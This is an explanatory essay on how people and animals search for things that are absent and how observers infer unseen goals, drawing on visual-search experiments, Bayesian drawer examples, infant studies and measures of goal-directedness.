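In 1928 Tolman's student Otto Tinklepaugh described what a small group of macaques did when the food they had come for was gone. A monkey sat on a chair and watched him put a piece of banana under one of two cups. He then raised a board in front of the cups and, after a delay, let the monkey get the food. On some trials he replaced the banana with a piece of lettuce behind the board.

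Tinklepaugh's best-known description is of one female monkey. She rushed to the right cup, picked it up and reached out, but her hand dropped without touching the lettuce. She looked around the cup, behind the board and underneath herself, and examined the cup inside and out. Sometimes she shrieked at the people in the room. After several seconds she walked off and, unless she was very hungry, left the lettuce on the floor. Yet monkeys that had watched him hide lettuce took it and ate it.

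Tolman regarded this as evidence of expectation. Both kinds of trial ended with lettuce under a cup, so the difference in the monkey's behaviour must have come from something she brought to the trial. Ormrod (2008) explains that, for Tolman, an animal learns to expect a reward, and this expectation affects what it does before the reward arrives. The reward does not simply act on the response that preceded it.

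The monkey's looking around is better evidence for this than her refusal of the lettuce. An animal that has just seen banana might refuse lettuce because it seems poor by comparison, but that would not explain why she looked behind the board. Hull could still say that seeing the banana had started the first movements of eating it, and that these did not suit lettuce. So the experiment shows that some effect of the banana lasted through the delay, but not what form it took. The monkey had also seen the banana shortly before, whereas a person can look for something that was never there.

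### Looking for a 2 among 5s

Psychologists study such searches by asking people to look for a target among other items, called distractors, on a screen. Participants press one key if the target is present and another if it is absent.

Kieras and Meyer (2026), in *Covert-attention shifting superseded*, reanalysed a large set of results that the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his co-workers collected. Nine or ten people did each task, with 4,000 trials per person. Displays had 3, 6, 12 or 18 items, and half of them contained the target. Each display stayed on screen until the person answered and then learned whether they were right. In the hardest task, the target was a 2 among 5s, drawn with straight lines like the digits on a calculator.

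| Target and distractors | Extra time per item, target present | Extra time per item, target absent | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar among green bars | About 0 | About 0 | 2.5% |
| Red upright bar among green upright and red flat bars | 9 milliseconds | 26 milliseconds | 3.2% |
| 2 among 5s | 43 milliseconds | 95 milliseconds | 4.5% |

In the hardest task, people needed about 1.3 seconds to find a 2 among 18 items and about 2.3 seconds to decide that there wasn't one, according to the straight lines that Kieras and Meyer fitted. When there was no target, people reported one on only 1.4% of trials. They missed targets more often, and the miss rate reached 9.3% in the hardest task.

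The drawer example suggests why a search takes longer when the target is absent. If a pin is equally likely to be in any of four drawers, someone searching them one by one will open (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5 drawers on average to find it. If there is no pin, they will open all four. With n places to look, the averages are (n + 1)/2 and n, so each extra place adds twice as much to a failed search as to a successful one. The ratio of 95 to 43 is close to two to one.

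But people can produce that ratio without checking items one by one. The eye typically rests on each point for about 250 milliseconds, so 95 milliseconds per item is too little time to look directly at every 5. Kieras and Meyer conclude that people take in several items at a glance. People may also stop before they have checked everything, which would explain some of the misses.

### What makes people give up

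*Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* (Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious, 2022) describes an influential model that Marvin Chun and Jeremy Wolfe proposed in 1996. In this model, a first glance gives every item a level of activation, which depends partly on how much the item resembles the target. The person then inspects the items one at a time, starting with the most active. The search ends when the person finds the target or when no remaining item is active enough to be worth inspecting.

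That cut-off rises after a correct "absent" answer, so the person inspects fewer items on the next trial, and falls after a miss, so the person inspects more. As this predicts, Chun and Wolfe found that "absent" answers gradually became faster during a run of successes, then slowed sharply after a miss.

Outside the laboratory, people rarely find out that they have missed something. Becker and colleagues give the example of someone who looks for scissors in a junk drawer, doesn't find them, and assumes they are somewhere else. But people know how long their successful searches took, so the researchers tested whether this knowledge affects when people give up. In their first experiment, 38 students looked for a small C with a gap at the top among 24 Cs, without being told whether they were right. On target-present trials, there was no target at first. After two seconds in one block of trials,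 and four in the other, the computer waited for the next eye movement and put a target where the eye landed. People do not notice such changes during an eye movement, so it seemed to the students that they had found the target themselves.

In the block where targets took about two seconds longer to find, people searched about 0.65 seconds longer before answering "absent". The effect was small and only just statistically significant, but the displays can't explain it, because both blocks used the same kind of target-absent display. People were adjusting their search time to how long targets usually took to find.

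Later models end the search in different ways. *Competitive guided search* (Moran, Zehetleitner and colleagues, 2015) includes a "quitting unit" that competes with the items for selection. A more recent model by Wolfe has something like an unreliable timer. Kieras and Meyer use neither in their basic model. Their simulated searcher treats an item as a possible target until its shape is clear, moves its eyes to the nearest possible target, and answers "absent" as soon as everything looks like a distractor. It misses targets because closely packed items can exchange shapes in its vision, so a 2 may look like a 5. In the hardest task, the model closely fits both the response times and the errors.

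These models could predict different behavior from the person at the drawers. If the fourth drawer were stuck, someone following Kieras and Meyer's rule would keep trying to open it, because it might still contain a pin, while someone following a timer would give up when the time ran out, whether or not the drawer had opened.

People also seem to start with some idea of how long to look. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* (Mazor, 2025) reports an experiment in which people looked for a red dot either among blue dots, which is easy, or among blue dots and red squares, which is harder. The first four trials never contained a target. Even on the first trial, with no earlier trials to learn from, people in the easy search answered "absent" quickly however many items there were, while those in the hard search took longer when there were more. Wolfe and others (2025)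 found that mixing four search tasks together left people's behaviour much the same, even when there was no target. This suggests that people can settle on when to stop without a long run of one task.

People can be wrong about how long they need to search, though. A backwards N stands out at once among ordinary Ns, so a person could safely answer "absent" if nothing stood out. Yet when there is no backwards N, people search as though they had to check the letters one by one. Mazor attributes this to their not knowing how easily they would notice a backwards N. If so, how long they search depends on how conspicuous they expect the target to be, rather than how conspicuous it would actually be.

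The target people are looking for also changes how other objects affect their search. The psychologist Jeff Moher found that adding a conspicuous distractor made people answer "absent" sooner and miss more targets. Becker, Moher and colleagues (2025), in *Salient distractors influence information accrual rather than quitting threshold in visual search*, later found that this effect reversed when the distractor shared features with the target. Searchers must therefore register the resemblance by comparing the distractor with some standard, which psychologists call a template. They have this template whether or not the display contains a target.

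### The chances in four drawers

We can work out how much each empty drawer should change a searcher's mind. Suppose the person in the pinless house thinks each of the four drawers has a 20% chance of holding the pin, with a 20% chance that there is no pin, and never overlooks a pin in a drawer they open. After three empty drawers, either the pin is in the fourth or there is no pin. These two possibilities started out equally likely, so each now has a 50% chance.

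Real searchers do overlook things. If a look finds a pin that is there only 80% of the time, an empty-looking drawer keeps a fifth of its original chance. After one pass through all four drawers, the chance that the pin was there and the searcher missed it is

4 × 20% × 0.2 = 16%

The chance that there was no pin to begin with is still 20%. These are the only ways to have found nothing, so the chance of no pin is now

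20 / (20 + 16) ≈ 56%

| Drawers searched without success | Chance of no pin if looks never miss | Chance of no pin if looks succeed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| One | 25% | 24% |
| Two | 33% | 29% |
| Three | 50% | 38% |
| Four | 100% | 56% |
| All four, twice | 100% | 86% |
| All four, three times | 100% | 97% |

Finding a pin would settle the question immediately, but when a look can miss a pin, not finding one always leaves some doubt. People's confidence shows a similar difference. In *Confidence in incomplete visual search*, Men and Schütz (2025) had people search two displays and choose the answer they felt surer of. People tended to choose answers that the target was present.

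The same reasoning explains why people go back to places they have already searched. Someone who keeps pins with the sewing things might give that drawer a 40% chance and the other three about 13% each, so it makes sense to start with the sewing drawer. After one unsuccessful look, its share falls from 40 to 8, below the others' 13, so the searcher should move on. After an unsuccessful look in each of the others, their shares fall below 3, and the sewing drawer is again the best place to look.

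The 80% describes the searcher, not the drawers. Mazor illustrates this with a shopper looking for a durian, a very strong-smelling fruit. The shopper smells nothing, wonders whether something is wrong with their nose, and sniffs a mandarin. The mandarin doesn't show whether the shop has a durian, but if the shopper can smell it, the lack of durian smell becomes better evidence that there isn't one. Similarly, someone who had just overlooked a thimble in drawer 1 would have reason to be less sure that the drawers that looked empty were empty.

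These calculations depend on what the searcher thinks at the start, how likely they are to spot the pin if they look in the right place, and what they have found so far, not on the fact that the house has no pin. They also require a complete list of places where the pin could be. Someone trying to build a perpetual motion machine has no complete list of possible designs. Each failure rules out one design but leaves endless others to try, so a long series of failures may do little to change the inventor's mind.

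### When another look costs too much

The searcher cannot determine from the table when to stop, because a 14% chance of a pin may or may not be worth pursuing. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* (2019) gives the example of someone who has lost their car keys and has to weigh the time saved by leaving a room against the risk that the keys are in it.

Let v be the value of having the pin and c the cost of one look in a drawer, both measured in minutes of the searcher's time. With 80% looks, the first pass has a 64% chance of finding the pin. It takes 3.04 looks on average, because the searcher stops on finding one. The pass is worthwhile if

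0.64v > 3.04c, or v > 4.75c

If that pass fails, there is still a 44% chance that the pin is in one of the drawers. A second pass would find it 36% of the time and take about 3.5 looks on average, so it is worthwhile only if v is more than about 10c. A third would succeed only 11% of the time, and v would have to be more than about 35c.

This gives a stopping rule. If a look takes one minute and having the pin would save 20 minutes, the searcher should go through the drawers twice and then give up. If it would save only seven, they should go through them once. If it would save only four, they shouldn't open the first drawer. They should never stop partway through a pass just to save time, because each failure makes the next unsearched drawer more likely to hold the pin.

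People do take effort into account when deciding to quit, though not always as this rule requires. Durgin, McDaniel and Moher (2026), in *Effortful responses change quitting strategies in visual search*, found that people change how they decide to quit when answering takes more effort. But Dewis, Metcalf and colleagues (2026), in *No stone unturned*, found much less sensitivity to the chances of success in a task that resembles searching drawers. People rotated four or eight cubes on a screen to look for a T among Ls on the cubes' faces. A T was present on half the trials for one group and on only a tenth for the other.

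By the arithmetic above, those odds should matter a great deal. If there is a 50% chance that four drawers contain a pin, one pass is worthwhile when the pin is worth at least 8.5 looks. At 10%, the pin would have to be worth nearly 49. Yet both groups uncovered about 95% of the faces before answering "absent", and those who rarely had a T to find did not turn the cubes any faster. Dewis and colleagues suggest that people may have followed a simpler rule, such as handling everything once. That takes little effort with only a few cubes, and people might well be less thorough in a cluttered house.

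People searched thoroughly but still missed Ts. They missed more when Ts were rare, and in more than nine in ten misses, the T was in plain view or the person had already uncovered it. A searcher can therefore open every drawer and still overlook the pin, so it is more realistic for our calculation to assume imperfect looks than perfect ones.

Deciding when to stop is also difficult after a partial success. Someone who wants every pin in the house, rather than just one, has to keep looking after finding the first, though there may not be another. In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people, and then a smaller group of radiologists, to find every faint face in pictures of forests. Each picture had up to two faces, and people had an average of 30 seconds per picture. They found a hard-to-see face less often when the picture also contained an easy one.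 They tended to stop soon after finding the easy face, and those who stopped earliest missed the most. Earlier studies of radiologists had given mixed evidence about whether early stopping causes such misses, but in this study it clearly contributed.

### Does the searcher have to represent the pin?

These studies support the view that a search depends on the searcher's current state. The template affects what the searcher picks up or pushes aside, expectations affect where they look and for how long, and the stopping rule determines when they give up. The person looking for a pin can have all three even though there is no pin in the house.

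It is less clear whether they are representations. Mazor thinks that judging something absent requires at least a self-model, a simplified inner description of how one's own perception works. A searcher who sees no pin in a drawer must also assume that they would have seen one if it were there before concluding that there is none. This assumption concerns a situation that does not exist.

A simpler mechanism can often do the same job, however. An animal eating berries could leave a bush when its berries per minute fell below the average for the area, keeping track of one number without thinking about the berries it might be missing. Chun and Wolfe's cut-off is also a single number, which rises after successes and falls after misses. Mazor accepts that such adjustments can explain behaviour after some practice, but argues that they cannot explain the first trial, when people had nothing to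 adjust to. This is a good objection if we consider only the experiment, but the participants had spent their lives looking for coloured things, which could have set their starting points without giving them a model of themselves.

The backwards N seems to offer better evidence, though it is not conclusive. People apparently misjudge what they would notice, and a state must be able to be wrong to count as a representation. But a badly adjusted thermostat also runs the furnace for too long, and we can explain this without giving it a false belief about the room. People also often cannot report what guides their stopping. Mazor notes that they stop quickly when a target's colour would make it stand out, even though they have no introspective access to this knowledge.

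The template leaves the same question open, since Powers's network of nerve cells could tell string from a pin without any further description of a pin. Kieras and Meyer's program does follow a rule about a 2 even when no 2 is on the screen, but programmers wrote that rule, and nobody wrote a rule about bananas for Tinklepaugh's monkey. We cannot tell from her search behind the board whether she had an image of the banana or only the beginnings of a movement to eat it.

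## How can an observer tell what is sought if it is never found?

Anyone who had seen Tinklepaugh put a piece of banana under the cup, and then saw his monkey look behind the board, would have said that she was looking for the banana. They could say this without knowing what was going on inside her. An observer who walks in on someone going through drawers sees only the person, some string and some old keys, but may soon be confident that the person is looking for a pin. It is not obvious what could justify describing someone by a thing that appears nowhere in the scene.

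### The Mexican truck

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) studied such judgements with short animations. A triangle stands for a student who wants lunch from one of three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese or Mexican). The campus has only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. In one animation, the student leaves his office and can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

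Viewers judged that he liked the Mexican truck best and the Lebanese truck least, and that he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. No Mexican truck appears in the animation, and he ends up at the Korean truck, so the viewers cannot have assumed that people want whatever they go to.

Baker and colleagues explain these judgements with a model that works out what a sensible student would do and then reasons backwards.

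1. The model starts with a range of possible desires (how much the student would enjoy eating at each truck) and beliefs (how likely he thinks it is that the far spot holds the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing).
2. For each combination, it calculates what he would see on the way, how that would change his beliefs, and which moves would then get him the best lunch for the least walking. It assumes that he usually makes the best move but sometimes makes a worse one.
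3. It compares these predictions with the path he took, and uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each combination is.

In simplified form, the rule is

Pr(desire, belief | path) ∝ Pr(path | desire, belief) × Pr(desire, belief)

where Pr means "the probability of", the bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to".

An example with invented numbers shows why the Mexican truck ranks highest. Suppose the student has one favourite truck and expects either the Lebanese or the Mexican truck in the far spot. The six combinations are equally likely at the start.

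| Favourite | Expects in the far spot | Chance of walking past the Korean truck | Chance of turning back from the Lebanese truck | Chance of doing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | Lebanese | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Korean | Mexican | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Lebanese | Lebanese | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Lebanese | Mexican | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Mexican | Lebanese | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Mexican | Mexican | 90% | 50% | 45% |

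A student who likes the Mexican truck best has a 50% chance of turning back, because his second choice could be either of the others. The last column adds up to 90, and the two Mexican rows contribute 60 of that, so the chance that the Mexican truck is his favourite is 60/90, or about 67%, compared with 20% for the Korean truck and 13% for the Lebanese. The same arithmetic gives a 63% chance that he expected to find the Mexican truck.

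Turning back is the decisive step. When the student has only walked past the Korean truck, the Lebanese and Mexican trucks are level at 46% each. If he had then found an empty spot, he would have gone back to the Korean truck whichever one he had hoped for, and the other two trucks would have stayed level. Viewers reasoned the same way. When the far spot was empty, their ratings did not distinguish between his liking for the Mexican truck and for the Lebanese one.

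A drawer of string is like the empty parking spot, because someone looking for a pin and someone looking for a button would both move on from it. But if the second drawer held a suitable button and the searcher pushed it aside, an observer could rule out a search for buttons even though no pin had turned up.

Baker and colleagues compared their model and three simpler models with the ratings that 16 people gave to 73 animations. The table shows the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

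| Model | Match with judged desires | Match with judged beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The student already knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Simple rule based on which way the student moves | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The second model fails because a student who knew the Lebanese truck was behind the building would have no reason to walk there and come straight back. To explain a trip towards something missing, an observer has to allow that the traveller may be wrong about what is there.

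The figure of 0.91 is a little less impressive than it looks, because the animations fall into seven types and people's ratings of desires hardly varied within a type. The model predicts the differences between types very well (0.97 when averaged by type), but not the small differences within them.

An observer who knows the goal can also infer the surroundings. In a second experiment, 176 people learned which food carts a student preferred and had to work out from his path where the carts were. Their answers again matched the model closely (0.91). Similarly, if we know a friend wants a pin and see them close one drawer and open another, we can conclude that there was probably no pin in the first.

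However, these experiments show how people judge but not whether their judgments are correct, because the triangle has no actual favourite food. The researchers chose its paths, and they excluded five of the original 78 animations from the analysis because those did not fit the assumption of a rational student.

The model also leaves out curiosity as a rival explanation. Baker and colleagues point out that we could describe the student's immediate goal as seeing which truck was behind the building, and he achieved that. Suppose some students prefer Korean food but like to know what else is parked on campus. They would very likely walk round the building and come back, so they would fit the path better than any row in the table above. Viewers can reasonably prefer the Mexican truck as the explanation only because few hungry people are that curious. So an observer who names a missing target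 relies on a list of possible goals and some idea of how common each one is.

### Chases that infants do not see completed

The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely think that even infants can infer some goals they have not seen anyone reach. On their view, infants treat an outcome as the goal of an action if the action is the most efficient way to bring it about in the circumstances. *The role of behavioral cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy* (Biro, Csibra and Gergely, 2007) describes an early test. Infants of nine and twelve months repeatedly watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a large one. After the obstacle was removed, the infants showed less renewed interest when the small circle went straight to the large one than when it made the familiar but now unnecessary jump. Infants tend to look longer at things they do not expect, so they seem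 to have expected the shortest route.

Those infants had already seen the small circle arrive, but Csibra, Biro and colleagues (2003), in *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively*, first showed infants an action without its ending. A large ball chased a small one, which slipped through a gap in a barrier, so the large ball had to go round. In the test, the large ball either caught the small one or went past it. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when it went past, but nine-month-olds did not. In a second experiment, twelve-month-olds inferred a hidden obstacle from the way a figure moved, but nine-month-olds again did not.

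Wagner and Carey (2005), in *12-Month-Old Infants Represent Probable Endings of Motion Events*, repeated the chase with the same amount of movement in both endings. Twenty infants looked for an average of 14.6 seconds when the large ball missed the small one and 11.0 seconds when it caught it. This difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which checks for an effect in one direction. Another 23 infants saw the balls move without a chase and showed no preference between the endings, but the difference between the groups was not statistically reliable. Wagner and Carey called the ability fragile.

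In both studies the infants saw the endings several times, so after seeing the first they could have worked out what to expect. Southgate and Csibra (2009), in *Inferring the Outcome of an Ongoing Novel Action at 13 Months*, therefore showed 32 infants a single chase with a single ending. Half the infants saw barriers that forced the large ball to make detours. The other half saw the same movements without barriers, so the detours made no sense as part of a chase. With barriers, infants looked for 14.9 seconds when the balls ended up apart and 8.4 seconds when they ended together. Without barriers, looking times did not reliably differ.

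This is better evidence, because only the reason for the movements changed. But each group had just eight infants, and they may have realized only after seeing the ending that it did not fit. Southgate and Csibra think this unlikely, since the infants would have had to remember a long series of unexplained movements until then.

Experiments on where children look before an agent acts give more reason for caution. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* reports that nine-month-olds looked longer when an agent switched to a new goal, as if they had understood the old one. Yet when the experimenters swapped the two targets, the infants tended to look for the agent first at the old location. A replication in several laboratories, *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* (2019), found that infants anticipated a hand's path rather than its goal. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab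 direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 two-year-olds on a different task and found no evidence that they anticipated what a person was about to do. These studies do not refute the earlier results, since none of them repeated the chase, but they make it less clear what longer looking shows.

Even if we accept the results, the infants' inference is easier than the one about the Mexican truck. The infants could see the goal-object, the small ball, during the chase, so they had to infer only the goal-state, in which the large ball catches it. Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, argue that one-year-olds do this without attributing any mental states, by relating the action to a goal-state and the obstacles in the way. That may be enough to interpret a chase. But the student's walk round the building was an efficient way to reach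 the Mexican truck only on the false assumption that the truck was there, so an observer has to attribute that assumption to him.

An observer must also have some idea of the goal beforehand. Southgate and Csibra note that infants could not predict a catch without some experience of catching. But infants may not need to have performed the action themselves. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, Liu and Spelke, 2023) found that infants could infer the goals of reaches without having made any.

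### Is a goal anything more than a good prediction?

According to MacDermott, Fox and colleagues' *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), the philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may attribute a goal to something when doing so helps us predict what it will do. If having a goal is nothing more than being predictable in this way, a missing pin is no special problem. Treating the person as looking for a pin lets us predict that they will push the string aside, open the next drawer, and stop if they find a pin. These predictions are just as good in a house without pins.

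Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) point out in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that with this approach, nobody can measure a goal as an objective property of the agent, because several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. So if "a pin" and "a button" predict the behaviour of the person searching the drawers equally well, it seems that neither description is more correct.

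Realists about goals find this hard to believe, because the person knew what they were looking for before anyone tried to predict anything. They regard successful prediction as evidence of a goal, much as a high temperature is evidence of an infection, but not as what it is to have a goal. They can also point to cases where one seems to occur without the other. We can make sense of the triangle's path by supposing that it wants Mexican food, but it wants nothing. And someone in bed with a broken leg may want a pin without doing anything that would lead us to predict it.

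Dennett's defenders can answer both examples if they count predictions about other circumstances. The researchers fixed the triangle's path in advance, so the triangle would have turned back even if they had put the Mexican truck in the far spot. The person in bed would take a pin from a visitor. But this makes Dennett's view very similar to defining a goal by what someone would do across a range of conditions, and it faces the same problem of multiple goals. If two goals would lead to the same behaviour in all conditions, Dennett's defenders have to accept that there is no fact about which one the person has. A realist can say that an inner state or the person's history determines which goal it is, but still has to explain what makes that state or history concern pins.

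Realists also have a point that understanding an action takes more than predicting it. *Pro-social cognition* uses the example of someone reaching under a table for a pen. To recognise this as an attempt to pick up the pen, an observer has to make sense of the movement as something done for a purpose, not just expect the hand to stop at the pen. Similarly, someone who had watched the cleaner every Friday could predict perfectly which drawer the cleaner would open next without knowing why. So predicting the order in which someone opens drawers is not enough to justify attributing a goal to them.

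### Scoring a candidate goal

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a number, mainly in order to measure how strongly artificial agents pursue goals. In their example, a mouse has cheese on one side of it and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its score is the improvement in our predictions when we assume that it is trying, imperfectly, to get cheese, compared with guessing at random:

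(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

ln is the natural logarithm. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, but so does one that always runs away from it, so the score does not show whether the mouse wants the cheese or is avoiding it.

This measure defines a goal as a preference among outcomes, such as having cheese rather than not having it, so it does not require any cheese to exist. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is always zero for an outcome the agent cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard use this kind of case as an objection. In a maze without cheese, no route is better than any other, so a mouse searching hard for cheese gets the same score as one wandering about.

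By the same reasoning, the person in the pinless house would score zero for the goal of having a pin. One remedy is to score the person's search method across many houses, some of which contain pins. That would not help with someone trying to invent a perpetual motion machine, who would fail everywhere.

Someone also has to supply the candidate goals, or at least the features of the outcome that might matter to the agent. MacDermott and colleagues warn that if the list omits the right one, the score may be low even though the agent has a goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) presents this dependence as an advantage, because the measure makes the observer's interpretation explicit. That is useful, but the candidate with the highest score may still not be the agent's goal.

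One of MacDermott and colleagues' tests shows how this can happen. An agent could succeed by reaching any of several squares, and it headed for the nearest. The narrower goal of reaching only the nearest squares then predicted its behaviour better than the goal the researchers had set. Similarly, someone who would accept any pin but always goes to the sewing box might seem to want only the pins kept there.

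Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model find its way to a goal square on a grid and decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the decoded map. Many failures may therefore reflect a wrong map rather than the lack of a goal, as with the student who walked to a truck that was not there. However, the researchers could not reliably change the model's moves by altering its internal activity, so it is not yet clear that the map guides those moves.

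### How to describe a search that fails

When the object of a search never turns up, we should describe it as a kind of thing, and no more narrowly than the evidence allows. If someone searching a drawer has pushed aside nothing but string, we can say only that they are looking for something that might be in a drawer. If they have also rejected a good button and are holding a torn hem, "a pin" becomes a reasonable guess, though a safety pin might do as well.

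We should also keep to the notional reading, on which any pin would do and none need exist, unless something shows that a particular object matters. The student's path does not show whether he wanted that Mexican truck or would have been happy with tacos from anywhere. We could find out by parking another Mexican truck closer to his office. We could also offer an ordinary pin to the person looking for the grandmother's silver one. A refusal would show that they had a particular pin in mind, but not that the pin existed, so it would still be wrong to say that there is a pin they are looking for.

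Failing to find something is not evidence that nobody was looking for it. To show that a person was not looking for a pin, we need to see what they do when there is a pin to find. If they notice a usable pin in the second drawer, recognise it as one, and carry on opening drawers, they probably want something else. Finding a pin doesn't show that someone was looking for one either, since people also find pins by accident.
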